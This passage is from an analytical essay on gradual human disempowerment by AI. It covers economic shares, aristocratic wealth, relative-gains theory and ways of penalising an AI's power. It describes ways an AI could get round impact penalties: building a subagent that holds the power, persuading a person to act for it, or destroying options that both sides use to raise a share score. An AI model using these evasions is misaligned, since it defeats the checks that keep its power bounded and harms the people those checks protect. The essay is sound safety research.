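Suppose the AI's growth raises the number of outcomes the town can secure by itself from 16 to 64, while the number the AI can secure rises from 16 to 65,536. The town now has four times as many options, but its share of the combined total has fallen from half to about 0.1%.

Someone who objects to people having a small share of power could mean that it is bad in itself, however well people live, or that it is dangerous because a party with a small share is likely to lose options later. We can test the second claim against evidence about other groups that lost relative power, but that evidence can't settle the first. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether an AI's gain in power is a problem when people gain too, and they leave open whether the resulting inequality is undesirable.

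### Why a smaller share might be no loss

Barnett, who thinks AI could eventually drive wages below subsistence, argues that people could lose relative power peacefully and that this might even be good. Economic growth has often reduced the relative power of the most powerful groups, and Barnett's main example is the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Few people now regret that change, since aristocrats didn't have to become worse off for others to gain, and the people who gained mattered just as much as the aristocrats.

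Barnett thinks both points carry over to AI. People could live on property and investments instead of wages, as retirees do, and trade with AIs that have different goals. AIs might also have interests that count morally. Barnett would let AIs pursue their own goals, as parents let their children do when they grow up, as long as the AIs act peacefully and lawfully.

If AIs' interests do count, it is harder to say that a small human share is bad in itself. In Bales's example, people flourish on Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way. People are then roughly like a small, contented country if those systems live good lives, but most of the galaxy may have been wasted if nothing beyond Earth feels anything.

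David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025 that people who stay in control can still decide that AIs deserve most of the universe and hand it over. If competition decides instead, Duvenaud expects the winners to be locust-like beings that want growth for its own sake. This is a good reason to keep the choice open, but it assumes that people would give up power when they ought to, and ruling groups have rarely wanted to.

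### Getting richer with a shrinking share

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites an essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which explains how people could start out owning everything and still end up with a tiny share. When new industries appear, some of their value goes to newcomers, which in this case would include AIs. The existing owners can't invest in every new firm, because many of the fastest-growing ones start small and need little outside money. They also can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay, so customers keep some of the gains and can invest them.

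These losses compound. Suppose that in each round of growth the economy becomes g times as large and people keep a fraction r of the share they had. After n rounds,

people's share = rⁿ

people's wealth = (g × r)ⁿ times what it was

The table shows what happens after ten rounds if the economy doubles in each.

| Fraction of their share people keep each round | People's share after ten rounds | People's wealth compared with the start |
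|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 926 times |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6.2 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.11 times |

People get richer whenever g × r is more than 1. In the second row, they own almost nothing compared with the AIs but are six times as rich as before. According to the essay, something like this is plausible, with almost everyone living in great abundance while the human share shrinks towards zero. The essay also includes a guess that existing owners captured less than half of the value in past economic revolutions. At that rate, people would get richer only if the economy more than doubled in each round.

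Duvenaud also expects the average person to do well at first, possibly for a long time, as goods and services become cheaper and better. Problems would start once the machine economy had doubled enough times to make a basic resource, such as land or energy, scarce again. A family living comfortably on an acre of land might then look decadent, because the same energy could run millions of virtual minds. If land prices rose in step with the economy in the second row, they would be 1,024 times as high, so people who were six times as rich could afford only 0.6% as much land as before.

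In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes that people's share has to shrink. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to what the AIs cost to run, because it is easy to make more AIs. The AIs would then have nothing left to save. If their wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. People could also share in new industries by having AIs invest for them.

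In the discussion that followed, one participant pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Another replied that such rules would keep out AIs at least as often as people. On both points, the few people who are allowed to invest have the advantage. This fits Davidson's forecast that a small number of people will hold most of the economic power, rather than everyone losing it to AIs.

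### Whose AI is it?

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so a better motivated and more capable AI could increase their "effective control" of their situation. They would get more of the results they wanted even though they made fewer of the decisions.

By Heitzig and Potham's measure, people might gain power in absolute terms by relying on an AI. Moderately fallible townspeople who choose among 16 outcomes themselves have 2.4 bits of power, because they often choose wrongly. If they told an AI what they wanted and it succeeded 95% of the time, they would have log₂(16 × 0.95²) ≈ 3.9 bits, even though the AI did everything.

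But if the AI takes instructions only from the mayor, the mayor has the 3.9 bits. The same formula then gives −4 bits for a resident who can't influence the mayor and considers all 16 outcomes equally likely.

Jan Kulveit pressed this point in a reply to Davidson, asking whom a government's AIs would be aligned to. He argued that if they were aligned to the state in general, the officials nominally in charge would end up approving whatever the AIs proposed, and no human would have real power. If they were aligned to particular people, such as the president, a republic would be turning into a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals, and why an AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

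Davidson guesses that if people solve the technical problem of alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That may be right, but if most of the town's residents lose all influence to the mayor's AI, they are hardly better off because the mayor is human.

### What happened to the aristocrats

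Duvenaud reads the history of the English aristocracy very differently from Barnett. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. Yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms".

Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, tested several accounts of this decline using probate values, which show what people owned when they died. They found values for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in the period. They adjusted each value for inflation, to see whether peers were getting poorer, and separately for growth in GDP per person, to see whether peers were falling behind.

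British peers' wealth rose after inflation and kept pace with GDP per person up to the First World War, even though farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Their wealth began to decline with peers who inherited their titles from about 1922, and it fell more steeply relative to GDP per person than it did after adjusting for inflation. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, which summarises the research, puts peers' average wealth at over £20 million in today's money in the first decades of the 20th century and about £5 million later.

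Barnett's account therefore fits the decades before the war better, while Duvenaud is right that aristocrats eventually became poorer. But the timing doesn't fit Duvenaud's explanation, since aristocrats had stayed rich through more than half a century of industrial growth. When they did lose wealth, so did rich people in general. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth at the end of the 19th century and less than 20% by the early 1980s.

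Taxes seem to have caused much of this decline. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled from 20% to 40% in 1920 and reached 80% by 1950. Some of the apparent loss reflects tax avoidance, because wealth that peers gave away early or put in trusts is missing from the records. One estimate is that the richest 1% have hidden about 35% of their wealth at inheritance since 1920. If peers did the same, their average wealth was about £7.7 million rather than £5 million, which is still less than half of what it had been.

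Peers ruled Britain through the House of Lords until the beginning of the 20th century, and the heaviest taxes on them came soon afterwards. This is some evidence that losing relative power leads to absolute losses, although a world war came in between, and governments may have taxed the rich to compensate everyone else for their sacrifices in the war. The losses also did not ruin most peers, since the median peer in every decade left an estate worth more than £1 million in today's money.

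The records are less informative about the old landed families. The records start in 1858, when industrialisation was well under way, and Bond and Morton left out land held in family settlements, which was how many great families held their estates. Some rich newcomers also received titles, which raised the average wealth of titled people without making any old family richer. Bond and Morton allowed for this by following individual titles over time, and again found that wealth rose and then fell.

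The earlier period is harder to assess. Allen's *Class Structure and Inequality during the Industrial Revolution* (2017) estimates the incomes of England's social classes from 1688 to 1867, but its figures for landed incomes in 1846 and 1867 come from farm rents and leave out urban property and other investments. For 1798, Allen assumed that landowners got 90% of their income from rent and 10% from profits. These estimates therefore can't show how many landowners invested successfully in the new economy, which Barnett and Duvenaud would need to know.

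### When a rival's gain is dangerous

Scholars of international relations have argued about a similar question, with states in place of people and AIs. Liberals think that states mainly want to do well themselves, so a treaty that benefits both sides should be easy to agree. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also worry about their partners gaining more than they do. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

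U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. If a treaty gives a state 3 and its partner 5, a state with k = 1 values it at 3 − 2 = 1 and signs. A state with k = 2 values it at 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses, although it would have gained 3.

The formula doesn't explain why k should be high or low. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that the two schools traced their disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's model, states want only to do as well as possible themselves, but their situations vary, particularly in how much a state loses by using force. They care about relative gains when a rival could use an advantage to attack successfully with little loss to itself.

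In a simplified version with invented numbers, two states have 10 each, and a trade deal would raise the first to 16 and the second to 13. A lead of 3 is enough to win a war, and the winner takes everything, minus its losses from fighting. After the deal, the first state could keep its 16 in peace or attack and have 29 minus those losses. It would attack if the losses were less than 13.

If fighting costs 5, the second state should refuse the deal, because it would lose everything after signing but keep its 10 by refusing. If fighting costs 20, it should sign and get 13, even though its rival gains twice as much. In both cases, the second state wants to end up with as much as possible.

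When one side can use force with little loss to itself, this also undermines the usual reason for keeping agreements, which is that the other side can retaliate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay on Powell's work, uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each side loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if neither does. A side that cheats while the other cooperates loses nothing, and its victim loses 10. Cheating therefore saves the cheater 1 in the first round, but it loses an extra 4 in every later round in which the victim retaliates. If the cheater can eliminate its victim after the first round, it faces no retaliation.

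The number of parties also affects how much relative gains matter. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains seriously hinders cooperation between two states, but much less so in other cases. If there are only two states, one that gains 3 from a treaty while its partner gains 5 falls 2 behind its only rival. If eight other states gain nothing, it also moves 3 ahead of each of them.

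Duvenaud similarly argues that it has been safe to let other people become more powerful because property rights are strong and people are roughly equal in intelligence. Elon Musk could raise a private army, but Duvenaud isn't afraid that Musk will come and take his things. Both conditions might fail with AI. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* likewise predicts abundance only if peace lasts, and warns that AIs may coordinate more easily than people, which would make many AIs more like a single rival. Neither source estimates how much an AI would lose by using force. If Powell is right, that loss is a better guide to people's danger than their share of power.

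### Labour's share of income

AI could reduce workers' share of national income, which economists already track. In late 2026, US employees' pay and benefits made up about half of gross domestic income, after a long decline from a peak around 1970.

A smaller share of a growing economy can still be a larger amount. If labour's share fell from 51% to 50%, total pay would still rise as long as total income grew by more than 2%. Labour's share today is about half, while Kulveit and colleagues attribute 60% of national income to labour, but this gap is not a decline because the two measures differ. National income subtracts wear and tear on buildings and machines, and broader estimates of labour income include part of what self-employed people earn.

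The figure also cannot show that AI is the cause, since economists were debating the decline in labour's share long before chatbots existed. More importantly, it measures how income is split between workers and owners, who are also people. Labour's share could fall to 10% without AIs owning anything. That would be evidence for the concentration of power that Davidson expects, and it would make most people depend on investments or public payments. Whether they lost those too would depend on who could take them away, and income statistics don't measure that.

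### Can the law protect a weak party?

In response to the danger of force, Barnett argues that everyone else in society could easily join together to rob or kill any one person, but people don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. Barnett thinks laws could protect people in the same way from AIs that are collectively far stronger. A sceptic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system to keep humans out of their habitats.

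Unlike chimpanzees, people already have laws, and AIs would start out under them. But in human society, the law works partly because people have reason to uphold their neighbours' property rights, since they need the same rights themselves. AIs would share this reason only as long as they couldn't protect their own property without protecting people's. If they could enforce agreements among themselves without human courts, they would no longer have it.

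The aristocrats show another limit, because Parliament reduced their wealth legally, by changing the law. Davidson's proposal to tax AIs at more than 50% would use the same power to benefit people, but a government that no longer answered to people could use that power against them.

Kulveit worried, in reply to Davidson, that people who live on investments or a share of taxes on AI would depend entirely on the state to enforce property rights and collect those taxes. Davidson answered that people already depend entirely on the state today. Another participant pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can keep earning, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

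Davidson suggests making people less dependent on continuing state payments. The state would tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Someone who received 100 and earned 5% would have 5 a year even if the state never paid anything again. However, the state could still seize the investments.

Public payments could also turn people against one another. When people create their own wealth, one person's success doesn't usually hurt anyone else. Duvenaud argues that if they all live on a fixed pool of public money, more for one person means less for another, so each has a reason to want the others to have less influence. The government would also have to decide whose way of life deserved support. Duvenaud grants that people could still all gain by persuading the government to enlarge the pool.

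### Could people get their power back?

Davidson would mostly leave this problem for later. A sudden takeover by an AI or a small group has to be prevented in advance, but people could see a gradual loss of power happening, understand it better than they do now, and use powerful AI to help fix it. If it threatened everyone, they would all want to fix it.

This depends on people still being able to act once they have noticed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how a loss of influence becomes permanent. People first hand important decisions to AI, then their influence gradually declines, and finally they lose every realistic way of regaining it. Before that last stage, they may still have the authority to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

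Kulveit uses the British monarchy as an example of influence wearing away. The tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has little say over it. One reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Charles I's son, Charles II, became king under more restrictions, so even a violent loss of power was partly reversible. But Parliament invited him back because it wanted a king again, and an AI that no longer needed people would have no such reason to restore their power.

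People could also lose control before they lose ownership. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that shareholders usually have much less control over a company than its managers, who know far more about it and care more about each decision. If AIs ran companies that their human owners couldn't understand, the point of no return might come while people still owned most of the economy.

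Even if ownership is what counts, people who watched only their own wealth might notice too late that their share was shrinking. Suppose the economy doubles in each round and people keep 60% of their share, as in the second row of the earlier table. Suppose also that they can reverse the change only while they own at least 30% of the economy. Their share falls to 60%, then 36%, then 21.6%, so they lose the ability to reverse it in the third round. By then they are 73% richer than when they started, and still getting richer.

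## Can a penalty be made to register relative power?

A penalty has to include something besides the options people have now if it is to respond when they fall behind an AI. A designer could add the AI's own power, people's share of the total, or the damage the AI could do if it failed or turned hostile. These additions would register some losses that an ordinary option penalty misses, but none would register all of them, and some would stop the AI from doing many useful things.

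### Limiting the AI's own power

Attainable utility preservation already limits the AI's own power, because the AI loses points whenever its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals changes. This partly protects the town from losses that happen only if the AI gains power first, such as when it learns to cool its machines without the town's water or gets rich enough to outbid the town for land. It doesn't protect the town when its engineer retires without a successor, because that changes the town's abilities but not the AI's.

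The penalty makes the AI less useful, because most valuable work requires an AI to become able to do something new. If the penalty's weight, μ, is too high, the AI does nothing, and if it is too low, the AI may do harm. A designer could start with a very high μ and lower it until the AI begins to work, but *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) warns that there may be no range of μ in which the AI is both safe and useful.

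Suppose a harmless plan is worth 10 points and has a penalty of 2, while a harmful plan is worth 30 and has a penalty of 5. If the penalty's weight, μ, is above 6, both plans score below zero and the AI does nothing. If μ is 5.5, the harmful plan scores 30 − 27.5 = 2.5 and the harmless one scores 10 − 11 = −1. As μ falls, the AI switches from doing nothing to choosing the harmful plan, and no value of μ makes it choose the harmless one.

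*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, suggests building loopholes into the penalty for particular large effects, since designers often have a clearer idea of the good they want than of everything that could go wrong. But if the AI needs a lot of power to achieve the good effect, the loophole has to allow it that power.

Turner's penalty is also very small for an AI that grows in small steps, as the earlier figures showed. A fixed limit would address this. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and adjusting agency through a language model's internal representations, so that regulators could set stricter limits for riskier uses and hard ceilings to prevent society-wide harm. However, a model with little agency could still run a region's electricity supply, and the power would belong to whoever gave it instructions.

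### Limiting power over others

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, limit something narrower, the power that one agent has over another. They measure how much worse off an agent would be if its partner acted against it for a single step:

power = expected result − result if the partner does its worst for one step

The agent then subtracts λ times this power from its own task reward. When there is only one step, its score becomes

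(1 − λ) · expected result + λ · worst result

In one of their games, an agent can make a risky move that earns 3 but lets its partner cut this to 0, or a safe move that always earns 2. The risky move scores 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe move when λ is above 1/3.

They also trained pairs of agents to cook soup in a small grid world. Each agent had a distant pot of its own, and the two shared a closer one, where either could ruin the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. The pair could make 9 soups if one agent used the shared pot, and 8 if both used their own. With λ at 0.25, the agents earned about 10% less task reward, and their power over each other fell by about 60%.

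If the number of outcomes the AI can bring about grows from 16 to 65,536 but it gains no means of affecting the town, its power over the town stays at zero. Its power rises immediately if it gains a veto, even if it never uses it. The measure therefore matches fears about domination much better than a general limit on the AI's abilities does.

But the measure can also fall when the AI's position gets stronger. In the water deal, the town first got 50 and would have had 20 without an agreement. If the worst the AI can do is refuse to sign, its power over the town is 50 − 20 = 30. When air cooling strengthened the AI's position, the town's payoff fell to 30, so the AI's measured power over it fell to 30 − 20 = 10. The town had less to lose because it was already getting less. A penalty on this kind of power alone would therefore favour the deal that is worse for the town. Li and Dennis avoid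 this problem by keeping the agent's actual result in its score.

Another weakness is that the measure considers only a single step. If cutting off the town's electricity took two steps in a row, and neither did any harm alone, the measure would put the AI's power at zero. Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work. They also tested their methods only on agents that shared a reward, and the town and the AI don't share one.

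### Moving the power elsewhere

An AI that loses points for becoming powerful has a reason to make something else powerful instead. Armstrong explains how this could happen in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport from then on. To prevent this, the designer penalizes changes in how well the robot could pursue an auxiliary goal, which is to reach a red button accessible only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square. Moving closer or further away would change its prospects of reaching the red button, so it zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from the nearest square.

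Armstrong then lets the robot build a second robot. The first robot can do this while staying two moves from a glowing square, so there is no penalty. Afterwards, the first robot stands still forever, while the second steps on the square, teleports and presses the blue button. The penalty depends only on what the first robot could achieve, so it hardly limits the second.

A powerful helper could trigger the penalty by improving the first robot's prospects, but the second robot can avoid this by committing to take the first to the red button in exactly two turns if asked. The first robot could have done about as well without help, so its prospects stay the same, and it never asks. In the discussion of the post, Armstrong agreed that an ordinary helper would have an impact, so avoiding the penalty depends on the first robot being clever enough to build one that has none.

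*Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's summary of the problem, concludes that a second system lets an AI become stronger than such a penalty would allow, but not weaker. This largely defeats attainable utility preservation, which is meant to limit the AI's power, but not relative reachability, which requires the AI to keep its abilities. In the town example, the AI could stay at 16 outcomes and build another system with 65,536. Naiff and Goel point out that the AI may not need to build anything, since it could persuade a person to act for it. They add that gaining power also undermines reachability penalties, because a very powerful AI has so many actions available that it can change the world drastically and still be able to reach its goals.

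This trick works less well against a penalty based on what people can do. If a second system stops the town from building its dam, the town has lost that option whichever system is responsible. The penalty applies as long as the AI predicts what the second system will do.

Later work is meant to make the agents an AI creates obey the same limits. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI five aims in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid large changes in what it can achieve, and do its task. Nayebi proves a limit on how often the AI will break the safety rules, even if it has learned its aims imperfectly and can create other agents. The proof assumes that every new agent inherits all five aims.

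If attackers change those aims, the proof no longer applies. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and that is provably impossible. Inheritance also doesn't limit how many agents there are. A thousand obedient copies could do far more together than one, although they would all have to wait for human approval.

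### Rewarding a human share

A designer could instead reward the AI for keeping people's share of total power high. If people's own power stayed the same, growth in the AI's power would then lower that share, as would growth in the power of any other system the designer included in the total. But the size of the share depends on the unit used to measure power.

| Unit | Town's share at the start | Town's share after the AI grows |
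|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 50% | 0.02% |
| Bits | 50% | 20% |
| Turner's POWER | 50% | 48.5% |

A rule that people must keep at least 10% of the total power would forbid the AI's growth if the designer counted outcomes, but allow it if the designer counted bits. The unit matters for any required share below a half. To hold a quarter of the total, the town would need about 40 outcomes if power is measured in bits, but almost 22,000 if it is measured in outcomes. If the rule demands a half, the unit makes no difference, because matching the AI's 16 bits is the same as matching its 65,536 outcomes.

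The choice of unit can change whether people seem to be gaining or losing ground. Suppose the town grows from 4 bits to 6 while an AI grows from 8 to 11. The town's share of the bits rises from 33% to 35%, but its share of the outcomes falls from 5.9% to 3.0%.

The measure also depends on which goals the designer lists. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, which distorts the count. If the town's list gained twelve yes-or-no choices about the colours of its market stalls, the town would have 16 bits and half the total. They suggest avoiding a separate list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But then the count depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states, and the town's measured power will still be higher if the model includes the stalls' colours.

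The town's share can also rise when both sides lose options. If the town drops from 16 outcomes to 8 and the AI drops from 65,536 to 256, the town's share of the bits rises from 20% to 27%. An AI with this objective could improve its score by destroying things that both sides use. The designer could refuse to reward any rise in the share that comes with a fall in the town's options. That would stop the destruction, but the AI would still have a reason to turn down growth that benefits both sides. In the earlier case where the town's outcomes rose from 16 to 64, its share of the bits would fall from 50% to 27%.

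Power counted as "human" may also be held by very few people. If the designer adds up everybody's bits, an AI that gives the mayor 20 bits and takes 4 from each of two residents raises the total by 12. Yang and colleagues prove a general result about this danger for an assistant that serves one user. Suppose that, compared with a reference assistant, it takes ten extra actions that each help the user but reduce a bystander's power by at least half a bit. If everything else it does gives the bystander no more than 3 bits, the bystander ends up at least 2 bits worse off.

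Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power, P, favours the weak, but it is hard to use in a share because it can be negative. For a thousand people with 4 bits each, P is about −6. A designer could instead subtract the AI's bits from P. As the AI's power grew from 4 bits to 16, the result would fall from −10 to −22, even if the AI could never affect anyone.

### Counting only what people can guarantee

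People lose guaranteed options only when the AI gains a way to interfere or they come to depend on it. In the earlier cases, a penalty for losing these options would apply to the unused veto, the threat to dry up the stream and the loss of the town's engineer, but not to the AI's switch to air cooling.

Useful systems often need the means to interfere. Suppose the AI has to run the town's electricity to provide the help that gives the town 64 outcomes. If the AI could use that control to block every change, the town can guarantee only one of them. A rule against any reduction in the number of outcomes the town can guarantee would forbid this arrangement, and it would also forbid a human electrician who could cut the wires.

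The same rule could be too weak for a very capable AI. Suppose the AI could block everything from the day it was switched on. The town's guarantee would be one outcome before the AI did anything, and still one after it had blocked the dam, the market and the school. The guarantee would never fall, so the AI would get no penalty.

Binding commitments, which Heitzig and Potham encouraged in their 2025 model, partly solve this problem. In their 2026 paper, they prove that if the AI could bind itself to any plan and dealt with a single, perfectly rational person, it would do at least as well by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway, since the person could then plan around it.

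Real people couldn't absorb every detail of a complicated plan. Heitzig and Potham therefore consider an AI with a limited number of buttons, each committing it to one way of behaving. The AI would group people's possible goals and choose a way of behaving for each group. This helps the town only if the AI can't take back its commitments, which is hard to ensure when the AI is more capable than whoever enforces them.

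### Assuming the AI might fail

A designer can also compromise between trusting a prediction of the AI's behaviour and preparing for the worst. Li and Dennis prove that their penalty on power, with weight λ, amounts to assuming that the partner turns hostile for one step with probability λ.

The town whose AI has never used its veto has 4 bits, or 0 if the AI turns hostile. With a 10% chance of hostility, the average is 3.6 bits, compared with 4 if the AI gave up its veto. The AI should therefore keep the veto only if that lets it provide at least another 0.44 bits of help, since 0.9 × 4.44 is about 4. The designer can also discourage dependence by assuming a chance of failure, but the earlier calculation for the town shows that this works only if the assumed chance is well above the true one.

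Rare disasters are harder to train for. Li and Dennis made a version of their kitchen in which adding the wrong ingredient caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points, and set λ at 0.0001. One method inserted hostile moves into the training games at random, and at that rate an agent would meet a hostile move about once every 95 games of 105 steps. Depending on the settings, agents trained this way either ignored the danger or fell back on a slow assembly line.

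The other method calculated the possible damage at every step and subtracted a ten-thousandth of it from the reward. This lowered the task reward by about 10% and reduced the agents' power over each other from well over 100,000 points to less than 150. But the method needs a simulator that the designer can rewind to see what a hostile move would have done, and nobody has one for a whole region.

Both methods also depend on the chosen probability, λ. At a tenth of that value, the expected damage would have been smaller than what the AI had to give up to avoid it. Neither method helps with losses that occur when the AI works as intended, such as by bargaining well or outbidding the town for land.

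### A floor under human power

The rule that Heitzig and Potham sketch for an AI with some other task sets today's level of human power as a floor for the long run. With their caution settings at 1, the AI may take an action only if

expected Σ γᵗ · 2^(−Pₜ) ≤ 2^(−P) / (1 − γ)

P is aggregate human power now, Pₜ is its value t steps after the next step, and γ is the AI's discount factor. A low total means people have a lot of power.

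For the town, where P = 4, a γ of 0.9 gives a limit of (1/16)/0.1 = 0.625. Suppose the AI proposes building works that would reduce the town to 3 bits while they last and then raise it to 5 bits permanently. If the works take three years, the total is 0.57 and the rule allows them. If they take four, the total is 0.63 and the rule forbids them. The rule allows some temporary losses, which a strict ban on any reduction would not.

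The floor moves, however, because the rule always compares against the town's present power. Once the works have begun, the town has 3 bits and the limit rises to (1/8)/0.1 = 1.25, which is exactly the total if the town stays at 3 bits forever. So although the AI had to expect a recovery before it started, the rule no longer requires it to finish if its task changes halfway through. The floor also drops if a drought or another AI reduces the town's power.

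Heitzig and Potham mention using the starting level as a fixed floor instead, but warn that this might make the problem impossible to solve. If the AI can't stop a drought from drying up the stream, it can't keep the town at its starting level. The same can happen with the moving floor when the AI sees a drought coming. With either floor, the designer has to decide what the AI should do when every action breaks the rule.

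Even when the rule works perfectly, it does not restrict the AI's growth. As long as the town keeps its 4 bits, the total stays at 0.625, exactly at the limit, however powerful the AI becomes.

The rule counts losses that the AI's growth will cause, if the AI can predict them and the list of goals includes them. For example, P falls if "own a plot by the lake" is on the list and the AI expects to outbid the town. A veto that the AI expects never to use doesn't affect P unless people act differently because of it.

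### Many AIs and human rivals

All these rules govern one AI at a time, but many parties can cause a loss together. Suppose 99 AIs and the town each spend 10 on the ten lakeside plots. The town can expect to win 0.1 plots, instead of the ten it would have won if no AI had bid. If just one AI had stayed out, the town could have expected about 0.101. A penalty based on the difference each AI's bid makes therefore counts only about a thousandth of a plot against that AI. Together, the 99 penalties account for only 0.1 of the 9.9 plots the town can expect to lose to the AIs.

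A penalty based on how much each AI reduces the town's options can miss vetoes entirely. If three AIs can each block the dam, the town still can't guarantee it when any one of them is removed, so no single AI counts as having reduced the town's options. Li and Dennis's measure has a similar gap because it considers partners one at a time. If two AIs could cut off the town's electricity only by acting together, neither counts as having any power over the town.

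The designer could drop the comparison with the AI's absence and penalise the AI whenever the town falls below its starting position, whatever the cause. But then the AI would have a reason to stop anyone else from changing things, which Naiff and Goel call the interference problem. It might prevent a family from moving to the region because the family would bid for a plot. It would also have a reason to gain enough power to control everyone else's bids.

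People compete with one another, and AI can change who wins without becoming more powerful. Suppose a rich neighbour uses an AI to find and buy the best plots. The neighbour gains the power, so a limit on the AI's power doesn't apply. If this AI refused, the neighbour could hire another, so comparing the outcome with what would have happened without this AI's help shows no loss. No penalty on AI affects a neighbour who outbids everyone else without using AI.

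Researchers have begun to examine this kind of help separately. *PowerBench* (2026) tests how much a language model helps users who want to shift power, and whether that depends on who asks, in which language, and whom the request would affect. It doesn't measure the model's own power-seeking or how concentrated power becomes. It notes that Anthropic's policies already forbid helping with the illegitimate concentration of power. But buying land at auction is legitimate, and the town can lose its plots that way.

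A regulator could charge the AIs for their combined effect. It would compare the region with one where no AI had bid, divide the loss of 9.9 plots among the 99 AIs, and charge each for 0.1 plots, about a hundred times the individual penalty. That would be a tax on the AIs' use of land, and only someone with authority over all the AIs could collect it.

### Strengthening people directly

Measures that make people stronger don't require anyone to work out which AI caused a loss, and they also help against human rivals. The town could keep practising its old skills. In the earlier example, this meant going without the bus service but doubled the bits the town would have without the AI. Nobody knows how much practice a real town would need.

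Being able to do without the AI also improves the town's bargaining position. After the AI switched to air cooling, the town got 30 from the water deal. If the town could make 40 from its stream without the AI, it would never have to accept less than 40. But practice at doing without the AI doesn't help the town win lakeside plots or remove a veto.

Owning part of the AI's business helps the town more with scarce goods, because the town's income can then grow with the AI's. Suppose the AI has 990 a year to spend, and the town has 10 and can expect 0.1 plots. If the town owned a tenth of the business and received 99 of the 990, it would have 109 to spend against the AI's 891 and could expect 1.1 plots. If the business then grew tenfold, the town could still expect about one plot, compared with 0.01 without its stake.

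Who owns the stake matters as much as its size. If the mayor owns all of it, the other residents are no better able to bid than before. Owners can also lose control to the people or AIs that manage the business, and a government could take the stake.

The table compares the designs with the four ways in which the town could lose out while keeping its 16 outcomes.

| Design | Weaker bargaining position | Loss of scarce goods | Dependence | Power held but not used |
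|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the AI's own power | Limits it if the AI would have to grow first | Limits it if the AI would have to grow first | Misses it | Registers new powers, unless another system holds them |
| Limit power over others (Li and Dennis) | Registers threats, but can favour worse terms if used alone | Registers the ability to outbid people, but not a bid already made | Registers it if one step is enough to do harm | Registers it if one step is enough to do harm |
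| Reward a human share | Registers the AI's growth, by an amount that depends on the unit | Registers the AI's growth, by an amount that depends on the unit | Misses it while the AI is helping | Registers growth, but not a veto as such |
| Count guaranteed options | Registers threats only | Registers it if the count uses worst-case totals | Registers it | Registers it, but may forbid useful systems |
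| Assume a chance of failure | Misses it if the AI works as intended | Misses it if the AI works as intended | Registers it if the assumed chance is high enough | Registers it in proportion to the assumed chance of hostility |
| Keep human power at today's level | Registers it if people lose goals on the list | Registers it if the goods are on the list | Misses it unless the AI also assumes it might fail | Misses it unless people change their behaviour |
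| Keep skills in use | Gives people a better alternative | Little effect | Prevents much of it | Little effect |
| Spread ownership | Gives people part of the AI's gains | Helps as long as income keeps up with the AI's | Little effect on lost skills | Helps only if the owners can control the AI |
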